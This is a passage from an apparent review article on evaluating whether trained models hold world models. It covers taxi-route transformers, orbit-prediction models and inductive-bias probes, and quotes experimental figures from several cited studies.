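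For example, suppose the taxi is at intersection A, and the directions for A and B are 48 degrees apart. If the signal for A has a strength of 400, the overlap alone produces a reading of about 268 for B. The model still identifies the intersection as A unless random noise closes the gap of 132. If the signal for A drops to 150, the reading for B drops to about 100, and the gap shrinks to 50. Once B's reading is higher than A's, the later layers favour the turns that are legal at B.

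The signal gets weaker when the destination is far away and when the route so far is unusual, while the noise grows with the number of moves. Conditions are worst when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its goal. This happens in only 0.1% of moments in rides like those used for training, but in 5.4% of moments in rides between random pairs, where it accounts for 57% of the illegal moves.

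Most of these mistakes don't lead to an illegal turn. The model represents intersections with the same legal moves by similar directions, which Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. If intersections A and B both have exits only to the north and east, a model that confuses them will still propose a legal turn. On the next move, the model can use the earlier positions it remembers to correct the error. During rides between random pairs of intersections, the model picked the wrong intersection at 1.5% of steps and recovered within five moves about two-thirds of the time.

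The next-token test can't detect this kind of mistake because the proposed turn is legal. A nearly perfect score therefore overstates how reliably the model tracks its position.

Beckmann and colleagues reproduced the failure in rides where the model had its position right. When they weakened the position signal and added noise, the model made illegal moves. They also classified 1,681 illegal moves by the activations just before each one. The last column of the table shows the share of the probability of an illegal move that disappeared when they removed the noise from other intersections and left the true signal unchanged.

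| Activations just before the illegal move | Share of illegal moves | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|
| An intersection similar to the true one is the most active | 25% | 80% |
| The true intersection is the most active, but others also promote their turns | 24% | 90% |
| The true signal has nearly collapsed, and an unrelated intersection is the most active | 29% | 63% |
| The model is inclined to give up and stop, and noise is unusually high | 16% | 74% |

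Overlapping directions explain only some of these cases well. When the signal for the true intersection has nearly collapsed, the most active wrong intersection typically has almost no overlap with the true one, so overlap can't be the main reason the wrong one is more active. In these cases, the model barely represents its true position. They are the largest group in the table and make up almost half of the illegal moves in the detour test.

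### What the compression test detects

Beckmann and colleagues argue that the same loss of position affects the compression test. They inspected 146 pairs of histories that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. In every pair, the correct intersection was readable at the end of both histories, but 94 pairs still failed the test. The researchers attribute these failures to errors that came later.

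The table gives the full results of the experiment in which they changed only the destination, using 60 pairs of 12-move routes.

| Moves to the destination | Typical length of continuation | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Compression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 5–11 | 43 | 0.10 | 1.000 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.933 |
| 21–30 | 72 | 0.27 | 0.817 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
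| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

They interpret this as the effect of longer continuations. That can't be the full explanation, because the score falls from 0.700 to 0.167 over the last three rows, where the continuations are all about the same length. The distance to the destination also matters separately. In another experiment, replacing a nearby destination with a distant one weakened the position signal in 86.5% of cases, even though the taxi's route was the same. For two histories with a distant destination, the model may therefore start out representing the correct intersection, but more weakly.

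The test's strictness also affects the score. Thirty continuations of 85 moves contain about 2,500 tokens, and a single failure among them fails the pair. If failures were independent, a rate of about one per 1,400 tokens would be enough to produce a score of 0.167.

The compression score is still correct, since the random-walk model doesn't meet the output-based definition. But the experiments undermine the conclusion that a low score means the model's map is incoherent. The model's perfect compression score on single next tokens also weakens that conclusion, because we would expect a perfect score if the model placed the taxi correctly after both histories.

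Beckmann and colleagues ran a repair experiment that gives a rough idea of how much the loss of position explains. After every move, they added the direction representing the correct intersection to the model's activations.

| Test | Before | After | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides between random pairs without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Rides that reach the goal despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
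| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The repair prevented most of the illegal moves in ordinary long rides, but it left about three-quarters of the detour failures and two-thirds of the compression failures. A stronger repair might prevent more of these, particularly if it also removed the noise. So far, the evidence shows only that the model fails some of the time on these two tests because it loses track of its position.

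Detours themselves don't seem to confuse the model, since the position signal changed about as much after a forced turn as after one the model had chosen. The model has trouble when repeated forced turns take the taxi far from its goal on a long, improbable route, where the signal is weak. This fits the original detour results, in which occasional detours didn't hurt the random-walk model's performance.

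### The models trained on shortest paths

The accurate map belongs to the random-walk model. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to the other two, with very different results.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly on at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where moving the taxi works more than half the time | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
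| Next intersection read by a probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with exactly the right legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Typical error when steering the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Rides that reach the goal despite detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

Both of the weaker models represent the direction of the destination fairly well, but apparently not the streets that lead there. The original conclusion largely holds for them.

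The type of route seems responsible. The noisy-path model is the same size as the random-walk model and was trained on more tokens (8.4 billion against 4.7 billion, counting repeated passes). A random walk uses every exit of an intersection equally often, whatever the destination. Shortest routes include only sensible turns, so a model can predict them well without learning where the other streets lead.

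Only 12.7% of intersections pass in a model whose current-state probe was 91% accurate, partly because the two papers count differently. If a probe were correct on 85% of visits to every intersection, its average accuracy would be 85%, but no intersection would reach the 90% mark.

The method used to read the taxi's position from the model's activations matters even more. On the shortest-path model, Beckmann and colleagues found that a trained probe was right 92.3% of the time, close to the 91% that Vafa and colleagues reported, while averaged directions were right only 53.9% of the time. So the activations contain the taxi's position, but in a form that often can't be read with simple averages. The preprint doesn't compare the methods on the noisy-path model, so the two papers don't settle the question for that model.

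The shortest-path model's map still looks poor despite the 92.3%. When the researchers used the probe's directions to move the taxi, the model responded correctly in only 20.5% of cases. Using the averaged directions raised this to 35.5%, still far below the random-walk model's 93%. The shortest-path model may make little use of much of the information the probe reads.

### Whether an unreliable map counts as learned

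The taxi models have different combinations of three separate abilities: having a map, knowing their place on it and finding a way to the goal. The shortest-path model has a compass, meaning a signal for the direction of the goal, but hardly any usable map. Without its compass, the random-walk model keeps to real streets but misses distant goals. When it has the compass but its position signal is weak, it heads the right way but turns into streets that don't exist.

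These abilities also develop at different times. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller model on random walks and tested it during training. After 1% of training, it had the right set of legal moves for 98% of intersections, but only 22% of intersections were readable on at least 90% of visits. The model apparently first grouped intersections by their exits and later learned to tell individual intersections apart.

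The random-walk model has a world model by the internal definition but not by the output-based one, so whether its map counts as learned depends partly on which definition we accept.

If every failure can be blamed on poor use of a good map, no behaviour could count against the map, so the claim that a model has learned the map needs independent support. The shortest-path model has none, but the random-walk model has some, because the researchers could move the taxi by editing its position and could prevent illegal turns by strengthening the right signal. It therefore seems fair to say that the random-walk model has learned most of the map but uses it unreliably in conditions that were rare in its training.

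Whether this is good enough depends on the model's intended use. Vafa and colleagues hoped that a sequence model might reveal the map of an uncharted city. The re-examination doesn't achieve this, because the researchers needed the real map to know which activations to average for each intersection. An accurate map inside the model is also of little use to someone who only wants to reach a destination if the taxi gets lost on long rides.

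The distinction does matter for improving the model. A model without a map would need different routes to learn from, but one that mainly loses its place might only need more practice under difficult conditions. Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on long rides that are still far from their goal. Two smaller random-walk models from Teoh and colleagues, trained for six passes over the same walks instead of one, offer some support for this. Their internal maps are about as good as the large model's, but they lose their place at most a third as often and complete about 78% of rides with detours, compared with 63% for the large model. Because they differ from the large model in both size and training, we can't tell which difference made them more reliable.

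## Testing what a model assumes when it learns a new task

Compression tests, detours and activation probes examine how a model handles the task it learned first. Fine-tuning it for a new task usually uses far fewer examples. These examples rarely determine what the model should do with every new input, so the outcome depends on its inductive bias. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues use that bias to test whether the model has a world model.

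Suppose we fine-tune a model to report whether parking is free on the small map of three intersections, and in one example it is free after the drive E, N from A. The drive NE from A also ends at C, so a model that generalises by state will conclude that parking is free after that drive too, while a model that generalises by the directions themselves might not.

### Random labels for states

Vafa and colleagues call their test an inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes used on Othello-GPT, it changes the model's weights. When a task has a finite number of states, the procedure has four steps:

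1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Label 100 histories according to the states they lead to, and fine-tune a copy of the model on them.
3. Record the copy's predictions for a fixed set of other histories.
4. Repeat with new labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.

A state that is missing from the examples has no correct label, so the researchers don't measure accuracy. They compare the predictions for pairs of histories:

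R-IB = P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

Here D is one of the random datasets, m_D is the model after fine-tuning on D, and φ(x) is the state that history x leads to. R-IB is the inductive bias towards respecting state, or how often the predictions agree for two histories that lead to the same state. D-IB is the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, or how often the predictions differ for two histories that lead to different states. R-IB corresponds to compression and D-IB to distinction, but both describe how a model learns rather than what it generates.

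Two states receive different random labels only half the time, so a learner that follows the states perfectly has a D-IB of 0.5, not 1. The published scores are rescaled versions of these formulas. In the main results table, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, but a sentence in the appendix reverses the scale. The table must be right, because it contains a D-IB of 0.99, which the formula can't produce, since any three histories with binary labels include at least two with the same label. The published D-IB therefore seems to be twice the formula's value, and R-IB presumably runs from 0 for coin flips to 1 for perfect agreement.

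As with compression and distinction, R-IB and D-IB should be read together, because a model that gave every history the same label would have a perfect R-IB, and one that labeled each history by coin flip would have a perfect D-IB.

### A line with five positions

One of the test tasks is a walk along a line with five positions, starting at position 1. The three tokens are a step left, a step right and staying put. A step left is illegal at position 1 and a step right is illegal at position 5, but every move is legal at positions 2, 3 and 4.

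Suppose a learner groups positions by their legal next moves. It then has three groups, {1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5}, and treats positions 2, 3 and 4 as the same place. It therefore merges three of the 10 pairs of different positions. Its predictions never differ for a merged pair, and they differ half the time for each of the other seven. Its R-IB is perfect. If all pairs count equally, its D-IB is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.35, compared with 0.5 for a learner with the right states. On the published scale, these D-IB scores become 0.7 and 1.

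A model could generalise in this way and still pass every test of legality, and even have perfect compression and distinction scores on its original task. To avoid illegal moves over a whole walk, it must tell position 2 from position 3, because only position 3 allows two steps left. But as Teoh and colleagues pointed out, a transformer's final activations needn't contain the whole state. They may indicate only which moves are legal next. If fine-tuning builds mainly on those activations, the model will generalise by the same three groups on the new task.

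### Comparison with an oracle

Orbits have continuous states, so two inputs almost never share exactly the same one. For these tasks, Vafa and colleagues compare the model with an oracle, a learner that receives the true state directly. Given a dataset D with inputs x_i and labels y_i, the oracle picks the function of the state that fits the labels best:

m*_D = the g in G that minimises (1/|D|) Σ ℓ(g(φ(x_i)), y_i)

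G is the set of functions that the researchers allow, such as linear functions, and ℓ measures the error. They then calculate how closely the predictions for two inputs go together across all the datasets:

I(x, x′) = −min over h in H of E_D[ℓ(h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′))]

The function h can adjust one prediction before the comparison. The orbit experiment doesn't use this adjustment, so I is minus the average squared difference between the two predictions. The researchers calculate I for the model and for the oracle, group pairs of inputs by the oracle's value, and plot the model's average in each group against that value. If the model extrapolates like the oracle, the points will lie on the diagonal. With random binary labels, the oracle's value is 0 for pairs in the same state and −1/2 for all other pairs, and the comparison reduces to R-IB and D-IB.

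### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated solar systems with one to ten planets orbiting their sun according to Newton's laws. They recorded the positions every week or every six months, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million of these sequences, about 20 billion tokens. They assigned each coordinate to one of 7,000 bins covering 100 astronomical units (1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun).

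The model's predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect predictions. A high R² is easy to get here, because planets move little between observations, and repeating the last position would already give roughly 0.998. But the model's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that baseline's for the next position and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

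An orbit's state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of this state, it did not extrapolate like the oracle. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, the model predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned it on about 9,000 systems with one planet each, plus two labelled moments from each of 1,000 test systems. They tested it only on states that closely resembled those in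 the training data. A symbolic regression program then searched for a short formula that matched the model's predictions in each of five samples, which the researchers call galaxies.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

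None of these formulas resembles Newton's law, and three don't contain the distance. An oracle that predicted each force from the two most similar labelled states recovered the correct law for all five samples. The examples therefore contained enough information for a learner that knew the states to recover the law.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence that the model's predictions are wrong. All five samples came from one fine-tuned model and one test set, so a single function produced all the predictions. If that function is too irregular for any short formula to fit well, we would expect the program to return a different poor approximation for each sample.

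The researchers also tried to make the task easier. They trained a new model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, then gave it two labels from each orbit and tested it on the rest of that orbit. It still generalised poorly, and the formula that best fit its force predictions was m₁/e^r.

An appendix extends the force task to three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers could not fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt placed the sun at the origin but did not label the values as forces. Most predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them either.

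Newton's law was certainly in these models' training text. The masses don't change within a solar system, so anyone who recognised the values as gravitational forces could have worked out the constant from one example and calculated the rest. The models apparently failed to connect the numbers with a law they could have stated. But the test covered only five solar systems and required the models to write out hundreds of small numbers correctly, so it is weak evidence about large language models in general.

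### Results on the line and in Othello

Vafa and colleagues ran the version with random labels on a transformer, two recurrent networks (an RNN and an LSTM), and two newer designs that also keep a running summary (Mamba and Mamba-2). After the models were trained on next-token prediction, each one's top prediction was legal 100% of the time on the line and at least 99.2% in Othello.

Each cell below shows the score of a model trained this way, followed in brackets by the score of the same design fine-tuned from random weights.

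| Design | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 (0.35) | 0.80 (0.75) | 0.63 (0.23) | 0.80 (0.99) |
| LSTM | 0.78 (0.46) | 0.92 (0.72) | 0.56 (0.44) | 0.61 (0.68) |
| Transformer | 0.48 (0.27) | 0.68 (0.74) | 0.70 (0.71) | 0.62 (0.84) |
| Mamba | 0.57 (0.26) | 0.87 (0.77) | 0.68 (0.30) | 0.73 (0.93) |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 (0.24) | 0.86 (0.79) | 0.65 (0.47) | 0.69 (0.90) |

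All five trained models did well when the line had only two positions and worse as it got longer, but the transformer consistently scored lowest. Its low scores are consistent with its ability to make legal moves without keeping a summary of its position.

The low R-IB on the line is particularly surprising. With 100 examples, all five positions almost certainly appear with their labels, so a learner with the right states could label every walk without guessing. Yet the transformer often gave different labels to two walks that ended at the same position, so its predictions must depend on something besides the position.

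The Othello results are harder to interpret because the untrained transformer did as well as the trained one on R-IB and much better on D-IB. If the scores measured only what the model had learned about Othello, training should have raised them.

The choice of test positions may be partly responsible. In ordinary games, two histories that lead to the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order, so a model could score high by ignoring the order. To prevent this, the researchers used 210 openings that all contain the same ten moves. But they also included the shorter beginnings of those openings, which don't all contain the same moves. A network that mostly ignored the order might still have had an advantage on these shorter sequences.

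Random labels also make D-IB a demanding test of whether a model knows the board. Two boards that differ by a single disc are as likely to have opposite labels as two that have nothing in common. A learner that represented every square correctly might still give similar boards similar labels. This would lower its D-IB but not its R-IB, because predictions that depend only on the board must be the same for identical boards. The trained models' R-IB of 0.56 to 0.70 is therefore better evidence than their D-IB that they don't know the board.

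### Grouping by legal next moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that these models group histories by something simpler than state, namely which moves are legal next, as the imaginary learner on the line does. To check this, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different states that share the same legal moves and for pairs that don't. A learner that grouped purely by legal moves would score 0 on the pairs that share them and 1 on the pairs that don't.

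| Design | Line, same legal moves | Line, different legal moves | Othello, same legal moves | Othello, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

All ten gaps go in the predicted direction, and the researchers report that all are statistically significant. But the models are far from pure grouping. Although the transformer's overall D-IB of 0.68 on the line happens to be close to the imaginary learner's 0.7, the separate scores show that it distinguishes positions 2, 3 and 4 much of the time.

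On the line, the gap has another possible explanation. Positions 2, 3 and 4, which have the same legal moves, are 1.3 steps apart on average, while pairs with different legal moves are 2.3 steps apart on average. A learner that tended to confuse nearby positions could produce the same gap without grouping positions by legal moves.

In an Othello experiment, researchers took models that had learned to predict moves and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. Even when a predicted board was wrong, it often had exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The models had recovered enough of the board to choose the next move, and their mistakes tended to be on squares that didn't affect that choice.

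*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces this bias to how such models learn. In any Othello position, some squares affect which moves are legal next and others don't. The part of the training signal that comes directly from the next token strengthens features that help predict that token, and the paper finds that this part causes the model's tendency to group boards by their legal moves. Squares that don't matter yet can become important later in the game, so the model still has a reason to represent them, but a less direct one.

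The random-walk taxi model stores intersections with the same exits in similar directions, so a related grouping appears there without any fine-tuning.

### Whether the scores predict transfer

A test of inductive bias would be more useful if it predicted how well a model learns realistic new tasks. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello models on three such tasks, including whether the board has more black discs or white ones. They combined the two scores into a single ratio, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and reported that its correlations with performance on the new tasks were between 0.46 and 0.97. They concluded that models with better inductive bias scores do better on new tasks.

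The published figures don't support this. The results table lists "unsigned" correlations, which omit whether the relationship is positive or negative. When recalculated from the scores in the paper, the correlations for accuracy have the same sizes, from about 0.48 to 0.96, but are negative, so models with a higher ratio tended to do worse on the new tasks. The untrained RNN has the highest ratio, about 23 compared with at most 4.5 for the others, because its nearly random predictions give it a D-IB of 0.99. It was also among the worst at all three tasks.

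R-IB alone correlates somewhat better with accuracy on the disc-counting task, at about +0.53. The correlation is in the expected direction, but with only ten models it is weak evidence.

The transfer results are more favourable to next-token training. On the disc-counting task, the trained transformer was 95.6% accurate, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. All five designs did better on all three tasks after learning to predict moves. Whatever they learned about the board helped them answer new questions about it, but the combined score did not reflect this.

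### Bins, noise and short memories

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, offer an explanation for the orbit model's failure. They point out that its 7,000 bins start out as unrelated symbols. The model starts with no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, so it has to learn the layout of space from the data.

The researchers found that the original model had learned this layout only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the model's representations of the bins with an R² of 0.86. For evenly spaced bins, this implies a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. Force in Newton's law depends on distance, so a model with such a poor map would have trouble calculating it. The researchers accept that the model might store a better map in a nonlinear form, and its accurate orbit predictions suggest that it has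 some way around the problem.

Using fewer bins reduces the amount of data needed to learn the layout. In small experiments with a single coordinate that moves back and forth, the error in the learned layout followed 1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Ten times as many bins would therefore need about 14 times as much data for an equally good layout.

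Another solution is to give the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up when a model repeatedly makes predictions from its own earlier ones. They added random noise to the positions during training, which taught their models to recover from these errors. With a suitable amount of noise, numbers gave better predictions than bins at every data size they tested.

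Even then, the model didn't learn Newton's approach when the researchers gave it up to 100 earlier positions. Probes recovered the shape and orientation of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but forces less well (about 0.9). The researchers call this a Keplerian world model because it fits a curve to the past positions and continues it. When they gave the model only the latest two positions, probes recovered forces (R² of about 0.999) better than the ellipse (about 0.9).

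A formula for the next position shows why a short context has this effect. If r(t) is the planet's position and a(t) its acceleration, then for a small time step Δt:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's current motion in a straight line, and the last term bends its path towards the sun. A model given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long history, so it has to compute the last term, which is proportional to the force.

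The result is less impressive because the same formula can be rearranged to give the force as approximately a weighted sum of the two input positions and the predicted output. If a model predicts well from two positions, the force may therefore be readable from its activations simply because they contain both positions and the prediction. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's conditions exclude similar trivial cases.

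The simulations were also simpler than the original ones, with a single planet, one time interval, and a sun whose pull had the same strength in every system. In the original data, the sun's mass ranged from 0.5 to 5 times our sun's. Two positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how heavy its sun is. A model limited to two positions would therefore also need the mass to predict the original orbits accurately.

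The original experiment left open whether next-token prediction, transformers or some detail of the setup caused the failure. After the reply, it seems likely that the division into bins and the long context both contributed, so the failure doesn't show that transformers in general can't learn forces. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, provide some evidence that using bins doesn't always prevent a model from learning forces. They kept 7,000 bins and next-token prediction, but added a training goal that links changes in the model's activations to each body's movement. In some configurations, this improved how well the model later learned forces from 25 labels per orbit, even though the added goal used no information about forces or masses.

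But the main criticism of accuracy scores still holds after the reply. The original model predicted orbits extremely well, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem. In the new experiments, anyone who used accuracy to pick out a model that had learned Newton's law would even choose the wrong one, because the models with long contexts made better predictions than those with short ones. The new results also do not show that the two-position model would generalise better to new tasks, since Liu, Sanborn and colleagues looked for forces only with probes and did not repeat the fine-tuning tests.

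### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it is meant to detect

A model could fail to adapt even though it contains the right information, because fine-tuning might not use that information or might overwrite it. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* argues that nobody should conclude from behaviour alone that a model lacks a robust world model, unless they can argue that the test brings out everything the model can do.

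In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this on a replication of the orbit experiment by comparing fine-tuning with a linear probe for the force. The table shows the results on 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training.

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe of the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
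| Linear probe of the unchanged model | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The model evidently contained a good deal of information about forces, which fine-tuning failed to use. Internò and colleagues also found signs that fine-tuning had damaged the model. The planet's speed and its distance from the sun became harder to read from the neurons that had changed most, while its mass was as easy to read as before. They attribute the damage to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every sun had the same mass.

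These results undermine the conclusion that the orbit model had learned nothing about forces, but they don't show that it had learned Newton's law. An average error of 24.5% is large for a quantity that follows exactly from the masses and the distance, and the formula that symbolic regression found for the probe's output combined a 1/r² term with terms that aren't in Newton's law. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues got a similar partial result from their own models with long contexts. Both studies suggest that models trained on orbits represent the force approximately in their activations.

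Overwriting also can't easily explain all the original results. Internò and colleagues trace the damage to narrow fine-tuning data with a single solar mass. Those data match the test on our own solar system, but the search for force laws used thousands of systems with different suns. Fine-tuning may still have damaged the model there too.

Fine-tuning can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making it seem that the original model had knowledge it lacked. Internò and colleagues studied models that were trained to predict a simulated supernova but did so badly. A linear probe on the best of these models estimated the gas's internal energy with an average error of about 140%. Fine-tuning the whole model reduced the error to 18%, presumably because the model learned the new task from the fine-tuning examples.

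The inductive bias probe partly avoids this second problem, because it uses random labels and tests how the model generalises instead of whether it can learn one particular quantity. But its scores still depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. When Vafa and colleagues increased the number of labelled Othello histories from 10 to 500, the transformer's D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85 and its R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58. Increasing the fine-tuning steps from 100 to 500 made almost no difference. The scores therefore measure how a model adapts when given a particular amount of data, which is what a developer with a similar amount needs to know. A poor score doesn't show that the model lacks the states.

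## Changing the question or the environment

A poor result after fine-tuning may reflect the new training as much as the original model. Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving the model's weights alone and changing the test. They still judge the model only by its outputs, but they choose tasks on which a shortcut is less likely to work.

Templates change the names and numbers in a question. Other tests require the same knowledge in a different form, or put a model in an unfamiliar environment and test what it has learned about it. One proof shows that an agent can succeed at a wide enough range of goals only if its behaviour encodes how its environment works.

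### Defining a concept and using it

Many benchmarks for language models are exams written for people. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that such an exam is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways people do.

A short exam can test a person because people's misunderstandings are few and regular. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

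Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let f* be the correct interpretation and F_h the set of interpretations that a person might have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions with this property:

If f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must therefore understand the concept. But a model might have an interpretation outside F_h that agrees with f* on S and differs from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

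The definitions imply that keystone questions are valid for models if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations. The "only if" claim doesn't follow, since a misconception that no person would have could still make a model get a keystone question wrong. The test fails only if the model might have a wrong interpretation that gives the right answer to every keystone question.

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for such cases in seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The keystone was a correct definition, which the models gave 94.2% of the time. The models then had to decide whether examples fitted the concept, write new examples under constraints, and edit examples to make them fit or stop fitting. In one case, GPT-4o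 correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that the word didn't rhyme.

The table covers only concepts that a model had defined correctly.

| Task | Published potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong | Range of published rates across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | 28% | 0.47–0.66 |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23–0.62 |
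| Edit | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29–0.52 |

The published rate for classification is double the share of wrong answers, so that random guessing would score 1. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling seems to inflate the numbers. The doubling also makes the tasks hard to compare, because classification has the highest published rate but the lowest share of wrong answers.

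A more serious problem is the lack of human scores. To show that the tasks aren't too hard for people, Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. In the review *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 305 benchmark papers had no human baseline and 146 had one. The omission matters more here because the argument depends on what people can do after giving a correct definition. A student could, for example, memorise the definition of Pareto optimality and still misapply it.

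Mancoridis and colleagues accept that one definition may not be enough. They simulated larger keystone sets, which also required several correct classifications, and found that passing them predicted only modestly better performance on ten further questions. This is good evidence that a few correct answers don't guarantee that these models will apply a concept reliably, but it doesn't show that people would do better.

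### Contradictory answers

The errors could come from a consistent misconception or from contradictory ones. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. They scored disagreement on a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 and o3-mini 0.03.

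"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that incoherence contributes to potemkin understanding. This may be true of some models, but incoherence can't explain the overall pattern. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves the most, yet made fewer mistakes than most of the other models when generating and editing examples. DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted itself but still got 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks wrong. Its mistakes probably have another source, such as a consistent misconception or a different standard for borderline cases.

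Another of their procedures needs no human labels. When a model answers a question from MMLU correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them and grades its own answers. It also writes slightly wrong answers and grades those, because a model that marked every answer correct would otherwise appear consistent. In one example, a model correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then graded this answer as wrong.

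Any disagreement means the model made a mistake in answering or grading, so the share of disagreements is a lower bound on the share of cases with a mistake. The published rate of 0.62 is also a doubled figure, so the argument supports a lower bound of 31%. This counts every mistake, whether or not the model misunderstood the concept.

*The Counterexample Game* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a model can apply concepts differently from people. Claude Opus and five people judged 60 proposed counterexamples to definitions. Opus accepted 60% of them, while the people accepted about 32% on average. Opus was the one that accepted the counterexample in 96 of the 108 cases where it disagreed with a person. This suggests that Opus applies a more lenient standard rather than making random errors. But disputed concepts have no answer key, so a different standard isn't necessarily a misunderstanding.

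### Quizzing an agent about its surroundings

A language model acting as an agent, choosing one action after another to reach a goal, could finish a task without learning much about its environment. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) test task completion and knowledge of the environment separately, using a method called Task2Quiz.

The agent first carries out tasks in a text game with rooms, containers, locks and keys. It then answers questions about the game, such as where an object is, which rooms are connected or whether a box is locked. A program selects tasks that together cover every room and object the agent can reach, so an agent that completes them has the chance to see almost everything. The benchmark contains 30 games with between 3 and 20 rooms, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions.

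The table shows the results for agents that could see their full history while answering.

| Model | Tasks finished | Quiz, all questions | Quiz, locations | Quiz, hidden properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 69% | 50% | 63% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 54% | 68% | 28% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61% | 52% | 63% | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34% | 59% | 63% | 44% |

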